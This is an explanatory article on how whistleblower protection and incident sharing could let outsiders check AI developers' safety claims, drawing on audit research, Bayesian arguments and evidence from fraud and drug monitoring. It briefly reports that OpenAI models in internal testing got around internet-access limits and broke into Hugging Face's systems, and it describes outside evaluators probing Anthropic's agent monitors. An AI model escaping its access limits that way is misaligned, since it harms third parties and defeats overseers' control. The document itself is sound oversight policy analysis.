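# Whistleblower protection and incident sharing as checks on AI developers' safety claims

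## Why outsiders find it hard to check a developer's safety claims

Whistleblower protection and incident sharing let the public learn about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) without relying only on what AI companies choose to publish. A whistleblower is an insider, such as a contractor or a current or former employee, who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower protection consists of laws and policies that forbid employers to punish whistleblowers. Incident sharing means recording cases in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the records to regulators, other companies or the public. Both practices are older than the AI industry. The United States passed a Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees in 1989, and its agencies have long collected reports of aviation hazards and bad reactions to vaccines.

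AI developers, the companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models, decide whether the results are good enough, and write the public account of the tests and the decision. Governments, customers and competitors usually have little other information. The case for applying whistleblower protection and incident sharing to AI starts from this problem.

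### What makes a claim verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) provides terms for discussing this problem. The report had 59 authors and grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. This standard is looser than proof, and the report distinguishes it from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program has some property.

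The sample claims that Brundage and colleagues give range from promising to follow the company's own data usage protocols to promising to act in line with society's interests. Someone with the right records could catch a breach of the first promise, but it is hard to imagine what record would show whether the company had kept the second. They see a general tension, because the broad properties the public cares about are harder to verify than narrow ones.

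The safety claims that developers make are spread along the same range, and they need different evidence.

"We ran this test before release" is among the easiest safety claims to check, because it describes a specific event with a date. Someone with the test logs and the exact version of the model could confirm it, and so could an outside laboratory that took part. But readers learn little from the claim, because a company can truthfully report that it ran a weak test.

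A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. "We follow our safety framework" is a claim about conduct over months or years, so the relevant evidence is records of decisions and exceptions, and the memories of the people who were present. Loose wording can also make the claim almost impossible to refute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes what several frameworks promise about outside testing. Anthropic's provides for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". A developer that never invited an outside tester could argue that it had kept either promise.

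A single counterexample would refute a developer's claim that no serious incident occurred, but confirming the claim would require searching through everything the models did, and that search can be no better than the developer's monitoring. Sometimes an incident harms an outsider, who notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When an incident stays inside the developer, the evidence is on the developer's own servers, and how much a lack of outside reports proves is a separate question.

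A developer's claim that staff may raise concerns freely is hard to check because, if it is false, the people who know this have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Its truth depends on what employment contracts say, what happened to the people who spoke up, and what everyone else expects would happen to them if they did. Reading the contracts would test part of the claim, and confidential interviews could test more.

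### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the evidence for a developer's safety claims is held inside the company, in unreleased models, internal logs, full test results and staff discussions. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have to keep some of this secret to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but they worry that the same concerns give a developer a reason to evade scrutiny.

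*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect a change of method, since the 2025 index used rewritten indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But scores also fell at companies that had taken part before, by 5 points at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta.

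Companies tend to disclose that they evaluated a model's risks, but they often give too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the evaluation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information usually leaves out the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A reader cannot detect softened or withheld findings from the published document.

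Outsiders can test a released model, within limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such research. Outsiders can't test unreleased models unless the developer invites them to, and developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research before releasing them.

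When a developer does invite testers, it usually only lets them send prompts and read the answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gathers evidence that audits limited to a model's outputs tend to miss risks, and that there is little agreement on what an outside assessment should cover or how to publish and act on the results.

Outside evaluators first saw developers' internal systems in 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe two cases. In March one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure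 data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. If they keep the promise, the gap between what insiders and outsiders can check will narrow considerably, though evaluators will still need the developer's permission.

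For now, a determined developer could probably mislead even a well-placed auditor unless somebody inside the company objected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information that the company supplies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Current audits reach the first level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible.

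Staff discussions are the hardest thing for outsiders to see. The same researchers describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Testing the finished model would not reveal this.

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations in 2020, covering institutions, software and hardware. The four institutional ones each address a different obstacle.

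- **Third-party auditing** is meant to get around secrecy. An independent auditor sees the confidential material and reports on whether the developer's claims are accurate.
- **Red teaming**, in which people attack a system as an adversary would, is for risks that the developer has not thought of.
- **Bounties** pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws. People with no tie to a developer otherwise have little incentive to look, and no formal way to report what they find.
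- **Incident sharing** addresses a lack of common knowledge. Outsiders can put better questions to a developer if they know what has gone wrong elsewhere.

Companies are discouraged from sharing incidents because a company that publishes its failures bears all the embarrassment, while everyone benefits from the lessons. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed that a neutral third party collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names, and that researchers monitor the resulting database for patterns. They defined an incident as any unexpected or undesired behaviour that causes or could cause harm, which includes near misses. They acknowledged that regular sharing would show that a company finds and admits some of its incidents, but that other mechanisms would be needed to show that the list was complete.

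In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) updated the proposals and cut them to seven mechanisms, dropping the hardware ones and keeping all four institutional ones. They described incident sharing as a classic collective action problem in which each developer fears for its reputation, especially if it cannot trust competitors to share similar incidents. They wrote that governments might eventually make sharing compulsory, and that anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party could encourage it until then.

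Neither publication made whistleblower protection one of its mechanisms, although both mentioned related policies. Brundage and colleagues wrote that employees can spot unsafe practices, provided they know what their company is doing, feel comfortable speaking up and have managers who take them seriously. They cited revelations about engineering culture at Boeing and called policies that ensure "safe channels for expressing concerns" key foundations for verifying claims, but none of their ten recommendations covers such policies. Avin and colleagues mentioned policies against retaliation in a sentence that begins "Separately", alongside healthy workplaces and environmental responsibility.

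One reason may be that they place motives mostly outside the scope of their proposals, while much of what whistleblowers report concerns motives and conduct. They write that trust in a technology rests mainly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people also rests on motives and integrity.

Whistleblower protection had joined the list by 2023, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called for it in a single sentence, along with incident reporting, registration of advanced systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. The 2020 recommendation was for developers to share more about incidents, whereas the 2023 paper calls on regulators to mandate both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies called for whistleblower protection in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

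### Testimony and records as evidence

Whistleblower protection and incident sharing now usually appear together, but they produce different kinds of evidence. An insider may know what managers had been told, which result they left out of a publication, and why, so outsiders can learn of intent or concealment from an insider's report. But the report is one person's view, usually of one company, and that person may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

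An incident record describes which system was involved in an event, when it happened, and what resulted. A single record rarely shows what anyone intended. Many records together can show the same fault recurring across products and companies, a pattern very few employees are in a position to see. Bommasani and colleagues add that a reporting system built around harmful outcomes can detect dangers that no regulator had thought to list. The system's weakness is that people don't file reports, and compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines.

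The history of tobacco, which Bommasani and colleagues recount, shows that outsiders can find evidence of harm without learning what companies know about it. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, without help from anyone inside a tobacco company. Litigation later brought to light internal documents showing that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. The main settlement came only in 1998. Serious AI incidents are far fewer and more varied than smoking deaths, which will probably make patterns among them harder to establish and evidence from inside developers more valuable.

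### "Trust but verify"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The report was published in June 2025 and is organised around the idea of "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Brundage and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2020. It has more force in domestic law than in arms control, because a state can compel a company to comply, while no higher authority can compel the parties to an arms treaty.

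Bommasani and colleagues use "trust" to mean recognising that developers know the most about their own technology and drawing on what they disclose. Verification means that somebody independent can validate the claims, and the report names protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers as ways to support it. The report considers disclosure necessary but insufficient. At least one developer, Anthropic, takes a similar position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but holds that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

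Many whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but as Bommasani and colleagues observe, a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reported that the company's claim to follow its safety framework was false might then have no protection. The researchers suggest that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk. For incident reporting, they recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes produced so many unhelpful reports that the useful ones were hard to find. An early system will therefore miss harms outside its definitions.

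The report did not endorse a particular bill. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes rules on whistleblowers and incident reports.

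## How much a report, or the lack of one, proves

Often there are no reports about a developer, and the developer may cite this clean record as evidence that it keeps its promises. How strong that evidence is depends mostly on the detection probability, the chance that someone outside the company would learn of a violation or incident if one happened.

### When silence is evidence of good conduct

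Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should shift a belief. It needs three inputs: how likely the belief was to be true before the evidence (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely the evidence would be if the belief were false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how AI developers behave.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 100 have broken their own safety frameworks, so the prior chance of a violation is 10%. Nobody files a false report. If the detection probability is one third, reports expose about 33 violators and miss the other 67. The developers with no report against them are then those 67 and the 900 that kept their word. The chance that an unreported developer is a violator is 67 out of 967, or about 7%, which is only slightly below the prior 10%. If the detection probability is 90%, only 10 of the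 910 unreported developers are violators, and the chance falls to about 1%.

In symbols, where p is the prior and d the detection probability:

chance of a violation, given silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the detection probability d is zero, silence leaves the estimate at the prior, p. The prior also affects the result. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a violation would still put it at 40% after silence if d is one third. A developer that wants outsiders to take its clean record seriously therefore has a reason to make reporting easier.

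### When everyone who knows stays quiet

Suppose 20 employees know about a violation, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so silence would lower the probability of a violation from 10% to about 4%. But if all 20 signed the same non-disparagement agreement, or saw the same colleague lose a job for speaking up, their decisions are no longer independent. In the extreme case, where they all speak or all stay quiet, the chance of a report stays near 5%, and silence lowers the probability of a violation only to about 9.5%.

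Real workplaces probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a contract silences all 20 people, and that otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report drops to 44%, and it would stay below 50% however many people knew. Ten years without a report under the same contract are also weaker evidence than ten independent years would be, because the contract may have silenced everyone throughout.

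Besides sharing the same fears, colleagues with the same training may all fail to see that something is worth reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

The 5% figure may be too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often people leak secrets, using three scandals that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each person who knew had the same small, independent chance of leaking, on purpose or by accident. The rates came to between about 4 in a million and 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Even at the higher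 rate, the chance that any of 20 people would leak in a year is only about 0.5%. The estimates are crude. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew, for instance by including all 30,000 of the National Security Agency's staff, which lowers the rates, but he used only exposed scandals, which raises them.

Advanced AI models take many people to build. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But they say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who ran a safety test may know the result without knowing that executives left it out of a publication. A company can limit the number of people who know by dividing up the work,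 and Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI development could reduce it further.

### How much goes undetected in other fields

The probability of detecting a violation is hard to measure because it requires counting violations that nobody noticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it for large US public companies using the aftermath of the Enron scandal. In late 2001 an accounting scandal broke at Enron, an energy company, and led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large public companies had used Andersen and now had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

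Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The share of companies caught is the share that commit fraud multiplied by the probability of detection. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, the normal probability of detection would be the share caught among the other companies divided by the share caught among Andersen's clients. For example, if 2% of the other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients were caught, it would be one third.

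The actual best estimate was also about one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Different measures of misconduct gave figures from 29% to 52%. The evidence supported the first assumption well, since Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The second assumption is probably too strong, but if some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden, the normal detection probability was even lower than estimated. In 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

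Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though the cases they counted are allegations that ended in settlements. The first example's 10% prior and one-third detection probability are therefore close to estimates for securities fraud. Public companies face compulsory audits, and lawyers search their accounts whenever the share price drops sharply. Few people outside an AI developer have similar access or incentives to check its safety claims, so one third is probably too high for AI.

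Reports of adverse drug reactions are a closer parallel to incident reports. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those that reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Most of the more serious reactions also went unreported, with a median of 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

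Drug monitoring can work at such low reporting rates because reactions recur. If 50 patients have the same reaction and each case independently has a 6% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. A one-off AI incident with a 6% chance of being detected will most likely stay unknown.

### Why a rising incident count is ambiguous

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how often use leads to harm, how much people use the system, and how readily they notice and report what goes wrong. The count is roughly the product of the three, as in this invented case:

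| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 30 |

Reports tripled although each task became half as likely to cause harm. Total harm rose by half because people used the system more. Someone who saw only the number of reports could not tell this system from one that had become three times as dangerous.

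Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires a measure of how much use the incidents came from. Self-driving cars have a good one, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their total mileage every year, as well as every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues found that media-reported incidents with self-driving cars stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles trended downwards, though not by a statistically significant amount. Deepfakes have no equivalent record of use, so the researchers used the popularity of open-source deepfake tools, which they accept tracks the availability of tools rather than risk.

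The developer of a chatbot or coding agent holds the usage figures needed to calculate an incident rate, and the choice of unit can change the result. An agent that works on one task for a whole day has more opportunities to do damage per task than a chatbot that answers one question. If a developer publishes incidents without usage figures, or picks the unit that makes its systems look safest, outsiders can't tell whether those systems are getting safer.

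A count of zero can also mean that incidents happened but weren't recorded. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, recorded no self-driving incidents in 54% of months, but California's compulsory reports included at least one collision every month. Abraham and colleagues label such gaps "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against treating them as evidence that nothing happened. Recent gaps are the weakest evidence, because self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be recorded.

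Comparisons between developers can mislead in the same way. Suppose two developers' models get equal use, and one developer reports 36 of its 40 incidents while the other reports 12 of its 120. Ranking them by reports would make the first look three times as bad, though it had a third as many incidents.

Some evidence suggests that companies with more internal reports can be better run. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 US public companies. They linked a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of these systems to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They argue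 that every company has problems, and managers who hear of them early can fix them. Good management might also produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, and findings about internal reports may not apply to public incident counts. Still, a regulator that punished high counts would give developers a reason to look less hard for incidents.

A high count of reported incidents doesn't prove that a developer is safe. To interpret the count, outsiders would need to know what share of its incidents the developer reports. An auditor could estimate this share by searching a random sample of the developer's logs for unreported incidents.

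### False and mistaken reports

The calculations so far left out false and mistaken reports. In the example of 1,000 developers with a detection probability of one third, if 5% of the 900 compliant developers also attract such a report, there will be 45 wrong reports and 33 correct ones. A report then raises the chance of a violation from 10% to only about 43%. Because most developers in the example comply, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong reports. The chance of a violation when there is no report is still about 7%.

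The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio of its probability if there was a violation to its probability if there was none. For the report, this ratio is 33% to 5%, or about 6.7. The prior odds of a violation were 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 6.7 gives the 43% chance of a violation. If the employee also attaches an internal email that is 20 times as likely to exist with a violation as without one, the chance rises to about 94%.

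A document can matter more than the report it comes with if it has no likely innocent explanation. An email in which a manager asks staff to leave a failed test out of the public account is strong evidence of concealment. A log showing that the model failed the test is much weaker evidence, since the log would exist whether or not the company disclosed the failure. Investigators also have to check that a document is genuine and ask what the employee left out, but they can compare it with the company's own records whatever the employee's motives. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check for reward programmes, which could pay only for independently confirmed allegations.

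A second report as strong as the first would raise the 43% to 83%, but only if its author had reached the same conclusion independently. A report from an employee who had only heard the story from the first would add nothing. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models potential abusers and their victims. When the punishment is large compared with the gain from the crime, each victim's willingness to report depends on whether others will report too. The reports can then carry almost no information about what happened, even when they agree. The paper proposes a lighter punishment as one remedy.

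How an authority responds to reports also affects how many it receives. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers an accused party who can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. If the authority acts only when someone complains, every intervention shows the accused that someone talked, and the threat can stop people from complaining. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise authorities to get people to complain first, and then to increase enforcement without making each intervention stronger evidence that someone complained.

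Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, examine how audits, including audits of AI developers, could expose whistleblowers. If an auditor arrives soon after a report and only a few employees knew about the problem, the company may work out who reported it. They propose that the auditor add random noise to the number of reports about each organisation before choosing which one to audit. The auditor picks a privacy level, δ. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits raises the company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most 5 percentage points.

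A simpler scheme, in which the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and picks at random, does much worse. With ten organisations, an auditor choosing purely at random misses the one with the most reports 90% of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that, at the same privacy level, the simpler scheme still misses it at least 80% of the time. Their own method works well when one organisation has far more reports than the rest.

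Any method with this guarantee limits how much a single report can affect the decision to audit. At a δ of 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. That may suit a regulator with hundreds of reports to weigh. But an AI regulator that received only one report about a developer, backed by a damning email, would have to choose between acting on the report and fully protecting the person who sent it.

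## From noticing a problem to a report that can be checked

An employee has to notice a problem, decide that it matters, find evidence and choose whom to tell before a regulator can assess the evidence. The process can stop at any of these steps, and even a complete report fails if the recipient cannot test it. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reads the company's public safety report and realises that colleagues ran one of the tests on a weaker version of the model than the one the company released.

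Most evidence about how people handle such discoveries comes from other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with fraud and safety violations the most common kinds of wrongdoing. They spent about 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reporting process and the apparent motives. They give many of their results as ranges, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the low figure and as a "yes" for the high figure.

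Everyone in the sample spoke up and was eventually heard, so the cases can't show how whistleblowers differ from colleagues who stay quiet. Beri and Baker recorded what they could find about silent colleagues, but that information was patchy. Famous cases are over-represented, and 73% of the cases happened in the United States. The sample has only 30 cases, so a single case shifts a percentage by more than three points.

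### Noticing a problem and deciding that it matters

At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Between 20% and 33% of the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. The proportion of senior people may be high because the sample is made up of famous whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it. They found that about 59% of the employees who sued were rank-and-file staff.

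Who can notice a violation depends on what kind it is. Baker and colleagues, who study how rival states could verify an agreement on AI, list the people likely to know about each kind. A secret data centre would involve builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and finance staff. Far fewer people could tell that a company had misreported a test, perhaps only the researchers who worked on the model and the managers who approved the report.

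The engineer then has to decide whether the mismatch is a violation, a mistake or nothing. Another team may have repeated the test on the final model, for example. Beri and Baker expect this difficulty to be common because breaches of AI rules may not be clear-cut. An employee might struggle to tell whether an unfinished system counts as high-risk. Stress can also cloud judgement. In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), which Beri and Baker cite, 13 of 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

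At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing was usually still going on and typically lasted about three years, so a report within a year was often soon enough to matter. But a developer may replace a model within months, so a report that takes a year could arrive long after the release it concerns.

Three deterrents were common: fear of retaliation (43–83% of cases), doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%) and social pressure (47–77%). The ranges are wide because the sources have less information on what held people back than on what drove them. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble motives, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts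 of each case.

### Finding evidence

An employee can often help investigators more by telling them where to look than by copying files. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces financial law, pays rewards to whistleblowers. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists identifying key witnesses and documents and explaining complicated transactions as useful forms of help. The engineer could write down which version of the model the team tested, on what date, with what settings, who approved the published account and where the company keeps the logs. A regulator with the power to demand records could then obtain the evidence itself.

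Contracts and statutes determine what an employee may lawfully copy, so this is a good point to consult a lawyer. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on limits in advance. A whistleblower could describe a suspected violation and say what to investigate, but could not hand over the developer's models, data or code outside a system designed to keep them confidential. This would protect trade secrets, but investigators would have to reach the records before someone deleted them.

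The SEC rewards only original information, which must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis. It pays less to people who delay reporting without good reason, partly because evidence becomes harder to obtain. It reduced eight awards for such delays in fiscal year 2025.

### Choosing whom to tell

An employee's manager can fix a problem fastest but may have caused it. A board can overrule managers, though it relies on them for most of what it knows. Regulators may be able to compel the company to produce records. Lawyers can't, but they can advise the employee and pass on a report without naming them. Journalists can make a problem public, but they can't demand the test logs.

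Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. One reason may be that companies often fail to act on internal reports. In the court documents that Dey and colleagues collected, employees who sued said their companies ignored most of the problems they raised, tried to cover up 10% and opened an internal investigation into only 6%. These figures probably exaggerate how often internal reporting fails, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has less reason to sue.

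*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each. Employees exposed 17% of cases, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. When cases are weighted by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rises to 24%, so journalists seem to concentrate on the biggest scandals. Employees may have played a larger role than these figures show, since some could have secretly tipped off the journalists.

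Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves.

### Staying anonymous

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. The overall share of whistleblowers who want anonymity is probably much higher, since a named person makes a better news story and is more likely to end up on a list. The employee's identity remained hidden in more than a third of the employee cases that Dyck and colleagues found.

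People who give their names risk retaliation. In the same study, 82% of the named employees said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed, although there were only 17 of them. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases and death threats in at least four cases. Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. Some people still go public for protection, because an employer may hesitate to punish someone the public is watching.

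An anonymous report is harder to test if the recipient cannot ask the whistleblower further questions. Follow-up can be extensive. One group of whistleblowers met investigators many times before sharing an SEC award of about $12 million. A lawyer or an anonymous online platform can carry messages both ways, but the whistleblower may still be easy to identify if the report describes a meeting that only three people attended.

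Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a government is determined to hide a breach of an international AI agreement. It might film its AI workers or tamper with their computers, so encrypted messages would not be safe. They propose that the agreement require employers to send all relevant staff regularly to a nearby building that the inspectors control, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Visits would also have to be the same length, or an employer could pick out the person who stayed to talk.

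During the visit, an employee could check the employer's official declarations against their own knowledge. They would read the declarations on a computer while a representative from each side, who could not see the screen, supervised. Someone who had never suspected a violation might then spot a false statement about their own project.

An employer could cheat by leaving people off the staff list or sending impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, check whether it is a normal length for that kind of work, and test whether visitors know the jobs they claim to do. The impostors could also reveal the scheme.

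Visits would be expensive for the largest firms in the AI supply chain. Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees. If every employee made a one-hour visit each year, each firm would lose about 50 years of full-time work. Baker and colleagues suggest inviting mainly the most relevant staff, which would save money but miss some potential witnesses.

A domestic AI regulator would rarely face an opponent as powerful as a government, but it could easily borrow the idea by interviewing every member of a developer's safety team for the same length of time.

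### Testing the claim

The False Claims Act has a well-documented procedure for testing reports. The whistleblower files a lawsuit under seal, so only the court and the government know about it. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, but it can ask for more time, and most cases stay sealed for about two years. Investigators interview witnesses and demand company records before the department decides whether to take over the case, which it does roughly a quarter of the time. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. Less than 30% of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied ended in a settlement, which they take as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence.

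The government can also end a lawsuit against the whistleblower's wishes. Brook Jackson, who worked for a company running some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over their scientific integrity. The government at first declined to join, then stepped in to have the case dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with federal health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. An appeals court approved the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Judge Don Willett, 2026). This power lets the government remove weak cases, but a government that wanted a particular AI developer to succeed might also use it to end a strong case against it.

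Recipients also need enough staff. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, of which about 12,000 came from just two people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 SEC employees sift the tips. Even with 50, each would have to handle about 540 a year, or more than two every working day. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each might take much longer to assess.

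Testing the engineer's claim would mean comparing the two versions of the model and judging whether the difference could have changed the test result. Few lawyers or accountants could do this. In False Claims Act cases, the Justice Department works with the agency that allegedly lost the money, so health officials can help it assess a claim of medical fraud. For reviews of AI safety frameworks, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an organisation that evaluates models, such as METR. A whistleblower office without its own engineers could also work with an outside evaluator, provided that the evaluator had no ties to the accused developer.

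### Ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports from across the AI industry:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty that results from their report.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for complaints.
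4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports through lawyers or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
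10. Consider adding an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The 30 cases support some of these recommendations better than others. Retaliation was common in the sample, which is a good argument for the third recommendation. But only four people sought anonymity, and only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the advice on anonymity and payment draws mainly on economic theory, experiments and the record of existing programmes.

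### How rewards are calculated

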